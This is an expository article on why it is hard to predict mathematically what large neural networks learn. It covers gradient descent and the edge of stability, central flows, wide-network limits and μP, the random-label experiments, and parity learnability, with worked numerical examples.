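# Why it is hard to predict mathematically what large models learn from large data

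## The training rule and what it leaves unexplained

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets from examples during training. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the best-known case. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and are trained on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rule that changes the parameters at each step fits on one line, but nobody can calculate from that rule and the data what the finished network will be able to do. Engineers can calculate a few properties of a training run beforehand and extrapolate a few more from smaller runs. They learn the rest by training the network and testing it.

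### Networks, tokens and loss

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Without the curve, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The weights and biases are the parameters. In symbols, the network is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters. People choose the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect, and training determines θ.

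A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidates. After the words "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again.

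During training, the model does not need to sample the next token, because the text already contains it. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log .44, which is 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", the loss is −log .08, or 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If "the" comes after "all", the same toy model gives it a probability of .77, for a loss of 0.26, so the average loss over the two tokens is 0.54. The loss of a real language model is this average over a great many tokens. It cannot fall to zero, because a phrase like "So long and thanks for" continues in more than one way in real text. The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible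 loss.

Nobody has to label the data by hand for this, which is one reason the training sets can be so large. The loss is a single number, but lowering it involves learning many different things. Jurafsky and Martin give examples such as "The square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence that ends by naming Virginia Woolf as the writer of *A Room of One's Own*. A network that predicts the last word of the first sentence has learned some arithmetic, and for the second it needs a fact about literature. The formula for the loss contains nothing specific to either subject. A model trained on text acquired its abilities, usually called capabilities, because they happened to lower the average loss.

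### The update

To lower the loss, the computer needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient holds that information. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the slope of the loss in that parameter: how much the loss would rise if the parameter went up slightly and the others stayed put. Training moves every parameter against its slope:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

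The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. This is gradient descent.

Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Logistic Regression* (2025) works through one training step for a model with a single unit, which outputs the probability that a review is favourable. The unit has two inputs, the number of positive words in the review (3) and the number of negative words (2). It has three parameters, a weight for each input and a bias. All three start at zero, which makes the probability .5. The review is favourable, so the gradient is −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new parameters are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Running the unit again on the same review gives a probability of .67, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40.

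So the step worked, but it also raised the weight on negative words from 0 to 0.10, as if they were a sign of a good review, because this one good review contained some. Other reviews are needed to bring that weight back down. The rule is the same simple subtraction at every step, and what the parameters come to represent depends on the examples it is applied to.

The slopes are harder to compute in a network with many layers, because a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers above it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described a procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that computes all the slopes in two passes. The forward pass computes the output. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, down to the input, to get the slope for every weight. Their update, Δw = −ε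 ∂E/∂w, is the line above in other symbols.

Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation for a large model, so developers estimate it from a small random batch of examples. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The batch size and the learning rate are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training. The weights start at small random values. A number called the random seed, also set before training, determines these values and the order of the data. Most developers of language models now use refinements of SGD such as Adam and Muon, which modify each step before applying it. Simon and colleagues list why these do better than plain SGD as an open question, so developers still choose the rule partly by trial and error.

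Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then train them on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, usually by people. The data and the objective change from stage to stage, but training still adjusts the parameters in small steps along a gradient.

### Power laws

If single capabilities are hard to foresee, the loss is surprisingly regular. As models grow, it tends to follow a power law, a curve in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For a model with N parameters one can write

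L(N) = E + A / N^α

where E is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. The exponent sets how fast the reducible part, A / N^α, shrinks.

The value of α determines how much larger a model must be to reduce the reducible loss by a given factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the reducible loss is 1.0 at some size and α is 0.1. A model ten times as large has a reducible loss of 10^−0.1, or 0.79. The reducible loss falls to 0.63 at a hundred times the size and to 0.50 at a thousand times. If α were 0.5, a model four times as large would be enough to halve it. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α, so researchers are tempted to extend the line beyond the models they have trained.

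Formulas of this kind, fitted to measured losses, are called scaling laws. According to Simon and colleagues, within one family of architectures the final loss depends in this regular way on network size and the amounts of data and computation. Researchers measure the exponents, and no theory yet derives them reliably for realistic cases from a description of the data and the network.

### What people designed and what they did not

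Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper and later won the Turing Award, described the puzzle in a CBS News interview, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The interviewer, Scott Pelley, could not see how the workings of these systems could be unknown when people had designed them. Hinton replied that people had not: "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm." He compared this to designing the principle of evolution. He said that when the algorithm interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but nobody really understands exactly how they do them.

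His own early paper contains small examples. In one, a network had six inputs, each on or off, and just two units between the inputs and the output. The output was supposed to come on only when the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, training had found a solution. In each of the two middle units, inputs at the same distance from the centre had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern added up to zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which guarantees that no other pattern adds up to zero. Nobody had written this scheme into the program, but Rumelhart and colleagues could describe it because the network was small enough for them to read the finished weights.

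A second network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, as triples such as a person, the relation "has aunt", and the aunt. Training used 100 of the 104 triples, and the network got the remaining four right. Each person had a separate input that did not indicate nationality or age. Yet after training, one of the six units that encoded people separated the English from the Italians, another represented the generation, and a third the branch of the family. These distinctions were implicit in the data, and the network learned them because they helped lower the error. Someone could perhaps have guessed them for two small family trees, but there is no list of useful distinctions from which to start guessing for trillions of tokens of human writing.

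Hinton's comparison with evolution fits in that a short rule produces something nobody planned. It fits less well in that developers choose the data and the loss, can stop a run and repeat it with one thing changed, and can keep a complete record of what happened, whereas biologists have nothing comparable for the history of life.

### Complexity and opacity

Simon and colleagues, who argue that a theory of deep learning is on its way, make a good deal of this last point. They break a training run down into the architecture, the data, the loss, and the training rule with its starting values and hyperparameters. All of these are explicit. While the run goes on, researchers can record every weight, every gradient and every value of the loss. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write. In many other sciences the equations of motion are themselves the thing to find out; here they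 stand in the code. (Companies often keep their models and data from outsiders, but that is ordinary secrecy, and their own researchers face the same difficulty with everything in view.)

On this account the obstacle is complexity. The effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, and all of them change at every step. The path of training also depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters. The claim that nothing is hidden needs some qualification too. Researchers can read the training examples, but theory treats them as draws from an unknown probability distribution, and for human language nobody has a compact description of that distribution to use in a calculation.

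Once the code, data, hyperparameters and random seed are fixed, the training rule determines the final parameters, apart from differences in how computers round numbers. But the only general way to find those parameters is to carry out every step of training. A useful prediction has to take less computation, by using a formula or a much smaller run. Simon and colleagues point to a precedent in fluid flow. Solving for the exact motion of turbulent water in a pipe is extremely difficult, but an engineer can predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent from the Reynolds number, which is calculated from the width of the pipe and the speed, density and viscosity of the water. Coarse properties can be easy to compute even when detailed ones are not, so the difficulty of making a prediction about a network depends greatly on which property one wants to predict.

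### Four kinds of prediction

The most modest prediction is whether training will be stable. If the learning rate is too high, each step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up the other side, so the loss climbs. Stability depends on the training rule and the local shape of the loss, and predicting it comes closest to a textbook calculation. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the steps diverge exactly when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate.

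A stable training run can end at a high or low loss. Power laws are used to predict that loss, but it is an average over text of a given kind, so we can't tell from it which tokens the model has become better at predicting.

When people ask how good a model is, most have test scores in mind. A typical test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school computer science. The score counts right answers, so it can stay the same while the loss changes. Suppose a model picks the answer it gives the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from .05 to .30 while a wrong one stays at .40, the loss on that token falls from 3.0 to 1.2, but the model still gets the question wrong. Predicting a score from a loss requires knowing how the probabilities are spread over the answers, which cannot be worked out from the average loss.

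The last case is a model's behaviour in situations that appeared in neither its training data nor any test. Researchers use "generalisation" to mean how a trained model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The easy case is when the new inputs resemble the old ones, as the four missing triples in the family trees did. The hard case is when a model meets conflicting instructions of a kind nobody anticipated, or works unsupervised on a task longer than any in its training. Test scores are weak evidence about the hard case, because a test covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Simon and colleagues compare the study of networks to three sciences: physics for the mathematical theory of training they hope to build, biology for research into the mechanisms inside trained networks, and psychology for the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Of the three,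 they place psychology farthest from their theory.

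## What is understood about gradient descent

People only partly understand gradient descent, even though, as Hinton remarked, they designed the learning algorithm. A textbook proof guarantees that gradient descent lowers the loss if the learning rate is small enough for the given loss function. In 2021, researchers found that ordinary networks violate this condition during much of their training, yet the loss still goes down. Later work explains why, using equations that closely match the path of training in small experiments, but parts of the argument remain unproven.

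### The classical guarantee

The proof depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. Write g for the gradient, |g|² for the sum of the squares of its entries and η for the learning rate. On a surface with a constant slope, one step of gradient descent would lower the loss by η|g|². Where the surface bends upward, the slope weakens along the way and the step gains less than that. If the curvature never exceeds S in any direction, the shortfall is at most ½Sη²|g|², and therefore

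new loss ≤ old loss − η|g|² + ½Sη²|g|² = old loss − η(1 − ηS/2)|g|²

As long as S is below 2/η, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, describe this as the traditional analysis, in which training is stable and the loss falls steadily when the largest curvature is below 2/η. Since the loss cannot drop below zero, the guaranteed decreases must have a finite total, so the gradient has to shrink towards zero. This is a modest result, because the loss may still be high where the gradient is zero.

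A one-parameter example shows what happens on both sides of the threshold. The loss ½Sx² has its minimum at zero and the same curvature S everywhere. Its slope at x is Sx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With step size η = 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. If S is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, and starting from x = 1, the steps lead to −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. Each step jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it, and the first reduces the loss from 7.5 to 1.9, exactly the guaranteed decrease. If S is 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so from the same starting point x goes to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, and after fifty steps it is about 117 away from the minimum.

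With many parameters, the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, and gradient descent behaves along each of its main axes as it would with a single parameter. If the curvature along even one axis is above the threshold, the steps diverge. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and the steps converge. At 0.11, the threshold is 18.2, and the steps converge along the shallow axis but diverge along the steep one. The classical advice would be to find the largest curvature and keep the learning rate below 2 divided by it.

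### What happens in networks

The curvature of a network's loss changes during training, which makes the advice hard to apply. Cohen and colleagues tracked the largest curvature while they trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so has none of SGD's randomness. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. With a very small learning rate, the curvature rose almost throughout training but stayed below the threshold for that rate, which was 600. The researchers call this rise progressive sharpening. They saw it across architectures and tasks but did not know why it happens.

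They then trained the same network at a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once the curvature reached 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the steepest direction, each swing larger than the last, just as in the bowl with S = 21. About 215 steps later, the swings were big enough to make the loss spike. Classical theory does not predict what happens next. The loss kept falling, with many small rises along the way, while the curvature stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. This regime is the "edge of stability" in the paper's title.

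A further experiment makes it unlikely that the number 200 was a coincidence. The researchers trained at the threshold of 200 for 6,000 steps, then cut the learning rate, which raised the threshold to 300. The curvature started to rise at once and levelled off at 300.

Using a learning rate small enough to stay within the guarantee slows training. One of the small networks took 3,700 steps at such a rate, against 1,000 at a larger one. The slowdown would be far greater for a standard image network of the VGG type. When that network was trained with steps so small that they approximate continuous motion, its curvature rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6. Someone who measured the curvature before training would conclude that any learning rate below 0.32 was safe, but the rate would have to be below 0.0009 for the guarantee to hold to the end. In practice, people train such networks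 outside the conditions of the proof, and they did so for years before anyone could explain why it works.

### How the swings lower the curvature

The explanation is a feedback effect, and an example with two parameters shows how it works. Berthier uses a family of such examples in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). With one of its constants set to zero, the loss is

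L(x, y) = ½yx² − ε(x + y)

where ε is a small positive number. For a fixed y, this is a bowl in x with curvature y. So y is a parameter that training adjusts, and it is also the curvature that decides whether training is stable. Each step of gradient descent changes y by η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.1 as before, the threshold is 20, and we set ε = 0.01. While y is below 20, the swings in x die away and x stays close to zero. Then ½x² is negligible and y rises by about 0.001 per step, which is a simple example of progressive sharpening. Once y passes 20, the swings grow. At y = 20.5, for instance, each is about 5% larger than the one before. When x is jumping between 0.5 and −0.5, ½x² is 0.125, more than twelve times ε, and y falls by about 0.0115 per step. Soon y is below 20, the swings shrink, and y starts to rise slowly again.

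The important point is that x² is positive on both sides of the bowl. The ordinary push on x changes sign with every jump and so cancels out over two steps, whereas the push on the curvature always goes the same way. Damian and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in general. Let w be the point around which the parameters swing, u the steepest direction, x the current displacement along u, and S(w) the largest curvature. Then the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

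∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the usual downhill slope, and the middle term drives the swings. The last term is the slope of the curvature itself, so a gradient descent step also moves partly towards lower curvature. This effect grows with the square of the swing's size. The classical analysis misses it because it approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is constant. The term appears only when the approximation is extended by one order.

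### Central flows

The individual swings are hard to calculate. With a single direction at the threshold they depend sensitively on the starting point, and with several directions they interact and often become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided the problem by averaging over them. The average of x over a few swings is zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of x² does not disappear. If σ² stands for it, the averaged parameters move according to

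dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This smooth path is the central flow. Its equation contains one unknown, σ², which the researchers derived from the experimental finding that the curvature stays at 2/η at the edge of stability. Only one value of σ² keeps it there, by making the swings push the curvature down exactly as fast as it drifts up. In the two-parameter example, that value is 2ε, or 0.02, which corresponds to swings of about 0.14 on either side. When the curvature is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the path that infinitely small steps would take.

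The central flow also shows that the learning rate, besides setting the speed of training, limits curvature and so excludes some possible networks. With a larger learning rate, training moves faster but is confined to a smaller region. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the ups and downs in the measured loss come from oscillations around it.

To test this, Cohen and colleagues ran the flow and the real training side by side from the same starting parameters. They used six architectures, including a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), on CIFAR-10 photographs and an artificial sorting task. The two sets of parameters generally stayed close, whereas gradient flow drifted far from the real training once the edge of stability began. The flow also matched the smoothed loss, the network's outputs on individual examples and the size of the swings. This is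 very close agreement for deep learning theory, where most earlier work predicted at best the general shape of such curves.

The same method partly explains why refinements of gradient descent work well. RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. When the researchers switched off the push towards lower curvature in the central flow for RMSProp, the flow moved into regions of higher curvature, where it had to take smaller steps, and training slowed. Part of RMSProp's advantage therefore seems to come from moving to regions where it can take larger steps, although this result is again for full-batch training.

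The agreement has limits, some of which apply to large models. The approximation gets worse as the learning rate rises. It often breaks down for networks whose units have response curves with sharp corners, such as the common ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. It is also less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than for squared error. And it covers only full-batch training. In the 2021 experiments with SGD, the curvature depended heavily on the learning rate and batch size but did not settle at a fixed value. It is also unclear whether SGD fluctuates around a single smooth path.

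The central flow explains what training does, but using it to find out where training ends up takes more computation than training the network. A computer has to keep re-estimating the steepest directions of the loss and how their curvature changes. That is why Cohen and colleagues could test the flow only on small networks. They expect it to hold for larger ones, since researchers have seen the edge of stability there too, but this is an extrapolation.

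### Two derivations from 2026

The 2024 argument was heuristic. It assumed that the swings are fast compared with everything else, and it took the constant curvature from observation. Berthier looked for conditions under which the central flow can be derived from gradient descent. He treated the loss as a steep valley plus ε times a gentle slope along it, and let ε shrink to zero. Three timescales then separate. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the curvature rises and falls in a cycle that takes a number of steps proportional to 1/√ε, and the drift along the valley takes a number proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 1/10,000, the two slower timescales are on the order of 100 steps and 10,000 steps. In the limit, the drift along the valley is the central flow.

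This gives the averaging a precise meaning. It also explains why, in the earlier experiments, the fluctuations in curvature died down with one direction at the threshold but grew again and persisted when a second direction reached it. Oscillating along any one fixed line cannot hold two curvatures in place.

Berthier's method matches terms of the same size without bounding the error, and he asks readers to treat the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume that the limiting path never exceeds the curvature threshold, although his own example shows that it can. Without the −εx term in the loss, x becomes so small during the stable phase that the swings take a long time to grow back. Meanwhile, the curvature climbs far above the threshold, and the eventual correction is large enough to make the run diverge. Some small sideways disturbance seems necessary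 to prevent this, and real training probably has plenty.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, started from a function of two successive positions of the parameters, w and w′:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/2η

The function's slope is zero only when gradient descent has come to rest or jumps back and forth between w and w′ forever. Both the central flow and an alternative, rod flow, can be derived from this function. Rod flow tracks the midpoint of two successive positions and the gap between them. It averages over only the jumps, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycle.

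In practice, this adds a version for Adam at settings that developers use. Its threshold is 38/η instead of 2/η, for a curvature that accounts for Adam's rescaling of the steps. In tests on three networks, both flows stayed six to thirty times closer to Adam's path than a smooth flow without swings did. For plain gradient descent the improvement was more than tenfold, though the tracking error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold. The largest of these networks had 156,710 parameters, and all of them trained full-batch on 5,000 photographs. Regis and Chewi do not prove that either flow stays close to the real path.

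### Very wide networks

Central flows describe how parameters move but require the loss as an input. Theory about networks with a very large number of units in each layer goes further and, in one special case, calculates the trained network itself. Width may simplify training, since Cohen and colleagues' curvature measurements in 2021 showed that progressive sharpening gets weaker as networks get wider.

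Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units. Its output is

f = c(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ)

where each hᵢ is the output of a hidden unit, often called a feature, each aᵢ is the weight on that feature, and c is a fixed factor. At the start the weights are random numbers around 1 in size, half of them negative. The sum of n such terms is typically about √n, so it seems natural to set c = 1/√n, which keeps the output at an ordinary size.

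When n is 10,000, c is 0.01. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then about 0.01, and a step with a learning rate around 1 moves each weight by about 0.01. Each move changes the output by only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but the changes all have the same sign, so ten thousand of them add up to about 1. The network can therefore learn the task while each weight barely moves. As n goes to infinity, the movement of each weight goes to zero, and the features stay at their random starting values.

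This makes the network solvable. Since the parameters barely leave their starting point θ₀, one can replace the network by its straight-line approximation there:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

With squared error and small steps, training this approximation is equivalent to an older method, kernel regression. The prediction for a new input is a weighted combination of the training answers, with weights that depend on how similar the new input is to each training input. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is the product ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), known as the neural tangent kernel, which can be computed before training begins. Simon and colleagues report that researchers can use this kernel to calculate the expected error on new inputs accurately if they account for the structure of the input data. Several theories of the scaling exponent are also based on the kernel.

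A calculation like this would be useful for a language model, but freezing the features removes much of what makes networks interesting. In Hinton's family-tree network, units came to represent nationality and generation, which no unit could have done in this limit. The theory also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. It may apply better to fine-tuning, the later training of an already trained model, than to pretraining. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the straight-line approximation during fine-tuning.

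If c is 1/n instead of 1/√n, the output starts close to zero and every slope is smaller by a further factor of √n. Multiplying the learning rate by n makes up for the smaller slopes. Each weight then moves at every step by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider, and the features change too. This limit is much harder to solve because the similarity between inputs shifts during training, but it still helps to describe the population of units as a whole instead of following each one.

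The same contrast appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. They changed only a constant that multiplied the output. With the constant at 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With the constant at 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still went down. The training rule was the same in both runs, so knowing the rule is not enough to predict whether a network will form new features.

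### Learning rates that transfer

The limit with changing features has been useful in practice. Developers need a good learning rate for a large model but cannot try many, because each trial is a full training run. They would like to find the rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, and the curvature threshold explains why.

Suppose we train only the weights a₁ to aₙ of the network above, without the factor c, and the loss on one example is half the squared error. The largest curvature is then h₁² + … + hₙ², which is about n if the features are around 1 in size. Training becomes unstable above a learning rate of about 2/n, which is 0.02 for a network with 100 units and 0.0002 for one with 10,000. A rate tuned on the small network would therefore make the large one unstable. If we set c = 1/n, the curvature is multiplied by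 1/n², so it falls to about 1/n and the threshold rises to about 2n. If we also set the learning rate to n times a base rate, the base rate has to stay below about 2 at any width.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, prescribes how the starting weights and learning rates in every layer of a network of any depth should change with width, so that each layer's features change by an amount that neither vanishes nor blows up as the network gets wider. Networks of different widths then train in similar ways, and a base learning rate that works well for a narrow network should be close to the best for a wide one. If twenty trial runs each use a hundredth of the final run's compute, the whole search uses a fifth of that compute, whereas twenty trials at full size would use twenty times as much as the final run. Simon and colleagues count the transfer of hyperparameters from small to large models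 among the ways in which theory already helps developers. Transfer also matters for measuring scaling laws, because a learning rate that suits some sizes better than others can distort a law fitted across them.

μP does not supply the learning rate itself, so someone still has to find the base value by experiment on the small model. The argument above also covers only width, and large models differ from small ones in other ways. For depth, there are two candidate rules, which multiply each layer's contribution by 1/depth or by 1/√depth. The two rules lead transformers to different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which of the two large-depth limits matters more.

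Gradient descent is better understood than it was in 2020. Researchers can say at what curvature a run becomes unstable, how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, and, for small networks, what path the curvature will take. None of this requires knowing what the data are about. Suppose two identical networks train at the same learning rate η, one on novels and the other on computer code. The threshold 2/η and the μP factors are the same for both. Their central flows differ, but only because the numerical values of the loss and its derivatives differ. A researcher who knew the full path of the curvature in both runs would still have to test the models to find out which could write a program.

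## Why the training rule alone does not determine what is learned

Even when the network, the training rule and the training photographs stay the same, changing the photographs' labels can determine whether the network learns anything that applies to new photographs. A theory of training that ignores the data therefore cannot predict which outcome will occur.

### True labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the training rule alone does not determine what a network learns. They took the CIFAR-10 photographs, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random class. Then they trained ordinary image networks by SGD, with the same hyperparameters as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, although the photographs contained no information about them.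 On new photographs, the networks were wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with noise, and the networks fitted that too. When only some of the labels were random, the error on new photographs rose towards 90% as the share of random labels increased.

A simple construction shows that a network with one hidden layer can represent such a fit if it has enough parameters for the number of examples. We place the examples along a line and give each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The output for the first example then depends on one unit, the output for the second on two, and so on, so we can choose the output weights one after another to get every label right. The surprise was that SGD found a perfect fit with settings that people had chosen for a different task.

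The result undermined the usual explanation of why trained networks work on new inputs. Classical learning theory limits the generalisation gap, which is the error on new examples minus the error on the training examples. The limit depends on how rich a set of functions the network can represent. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how closely the best function in the set can match random labels on the training examples, on average. Call it R, on a scale from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. For a task with two classes, the bound is, with high probability,

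gap ≤ R + a small term that shrinks with more data

If a network can fit any labels, R is 1. The bound is then uninformative, because it allows a gap of up to 100 percentage points, and no network can have a larger one. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that in most cases the measure is too weak to capture what deep networks do.

A cleverer formula would not help if it still left out the data. Suppose a bound on the gap between training error and error on new photographs depends only on the network, the training rule and the number of examples. These are the same for true and random labels, so the bound is the same too. With random labels, the training error is zero and the error on new photographs is 90%, so a valid bound must be at least 90 points. It is therefore at least 90 points for true labels as well, although the actual gap there is much smaller.

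*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why SGD must be able to reach more than a small, simple part of what the network could represent. If it could reach only such a part, the gap between performance on the training photographs and on new ones would have to be small. Since nobody can predict random labels on new photographs, networks trained on random labels would then have done badly on the training photographs too, but they did well. Deliberate restraints on training, such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also don't account for the difference between networks that generalise and networks that fit random labels. These restraints often improve generalisation somewhat, but networks can generalise without them and can still fit random labels with them.

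Networks can learn something useful about the data even when trained on random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes experiments that first trained networks on randomly labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them on different photographs with real labels. Training on random labels first helped in some settings and hurt in others, where the later layers had become too specialised. The random labels contained no information about the photographs, so anything useful the networks learned from that training must have come from the photographs themselves.

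### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that some dependence on data is unavoidable. Under this theorem, no learning method beats guessing on unseen inputs when results are averaged over every possible way of labelling them. For example, three input bits allow eight possible inputs, and if each is labelled 0 or 1, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose the training data include the labels of six inputs. Four functions agree with those labels, one for each way of labelling the other two inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). Whatever a method predicts for either of those two inputs, the prediction is correct for exactly two of the four functions.

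The theorem's average gives every function equal weight. Drawing a function that way amounts to tossing a coin for the label of each input, so the theorem describes a world in which all labels are random. Photographs and human writing are not random in this way, which makes the theorem less discouraging than it sounds. As Simon and colleagues put it, deep learning must rely on features shared by the datasets on which it succeeds, but the theorem does not identify these features.

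### A bias towards simple functions

Many researchers think that networks generalise because, among the functions that fit the data, training tends to find simple ones. Simon and colleagues cite Wilson (2025) among others for this view. On this account, it does not matter that a network could memorise random labels, because training will find a simpler function if one fits, and one usually does when the labels are true.

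A standard bound makes the idea precise. Fix a language for describing functions before looking at the data, and suppose the trained network's function takes K bits to describe. With n training examples, at 99% confidence,

gap ≤ √((0.69K + 4.6) / 2n)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If K is 1,000 bits, the gap is at most 8 percentage points, and if K is 10,000 bits, at most 26. Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to describe, because no description is much shorter than the list of labels. The bound is then 107 points, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative for true labels but not for random ones, as it should be. It avoids the difficulty with the classical bounds because K depends on the function that training found, and therefore on the data.

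This makes the random-label experiment much less puzzling, but it doesn't let us predict what a network will learn, because we have to train the network to find out how short a description its function has. It is also unclear what "simple" should mean. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity, such as program length or the size of the weights, and they note that researchers have described the bias towards simplicity precisely only in very specific settings. One is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Training such a network picks up the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first. This tendency is stronger with smaller starting weights, more layers or noisier batches, so even the bias depends on how we set up the run.

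### What SGD can learn in principle

Whether SGD can learn a task depends on the starting weights as well as the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that the starting weights matter so much that we cannot classify tasks as learnable or unlearnable by SGD without specifying them.

Abbe and Sandon proved that if some efficient method can learn a family of functions, then SGD using one example per step can learn it to almost the same accuracy, given a network of manageable size with specially chosen starting weights. A method is efficient here if the time and the number of examples it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of input bits. One can build the network without knowing which function in the family is the target. Full-batch gradient descent with a little random noise in each step cannot learn every such family,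 and the standard counterexample is the parity function.

Suppose an input has 50 bits, each +1 or −1. The parity of a subset of the bits is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The target is the parity of five of the bits, but the learner isn't told which five. Flipping any one of the five flips the answer, and someone who knew only four of them could do no better than guess.

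The difficulty of finding the subset is specific to methods that follow an average slope. A method designed for this problem can find it easily by solving linear equations. If each bit is written as 0 or 1, every example gives one equation, in which the unknowns represent whether each bit belongs to the subset. Slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to solve for all 50 unknowns.

Abbe and Sandon measure it by cross-predictability, which is how well one function drawn from the family predicts another on average. Draw two functions F and F′ independently, average their product over all inputs X, square the result, and average that over all pairs of functions:

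CP = E over F, F′ of ( E over X of F(X)F′(X) )²

If F and F′ are the same parity, their product is always 1. If they are different, the bits they share cancel, and the product is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them, which averages to zero over all inputs. For example, x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, which is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half. The cross-predictability is therefore the chance of drawing the same subset twice. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five bits out of 50, so this chance is about 1 in 2.1 million.

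When gradient descent minimizes half the squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to a given weight is the average over inputs of (f − F)g, where f is the network's output, F is the target and g is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The target affects the slope of the loss only through the average of Fg, which is its correlation with g. If g has an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2,118,760 candidate parities add up to at most 1, because different parities are uncorrelated. The typical correlation is therefore at most about 0.0007. If the subset can be of any size, there are 2⁵⁰ candidates and the typical correlation is at most about 0.00000003. The full gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and almost the same as for random labels, so a small amount of noise can hide the difference.

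The proof makes exactly this comparison, between a run on the true labels and a run on random ones. It gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^¼

where σ is the size of the noise, m is the batch size and J is the total length of the gradient steps in the run on random labels. When the batch is large and CP tiny, the last factor is close to zero, and unless J/σ is very large, the network can do little better than guess. With a batch of one, the factor is at least 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

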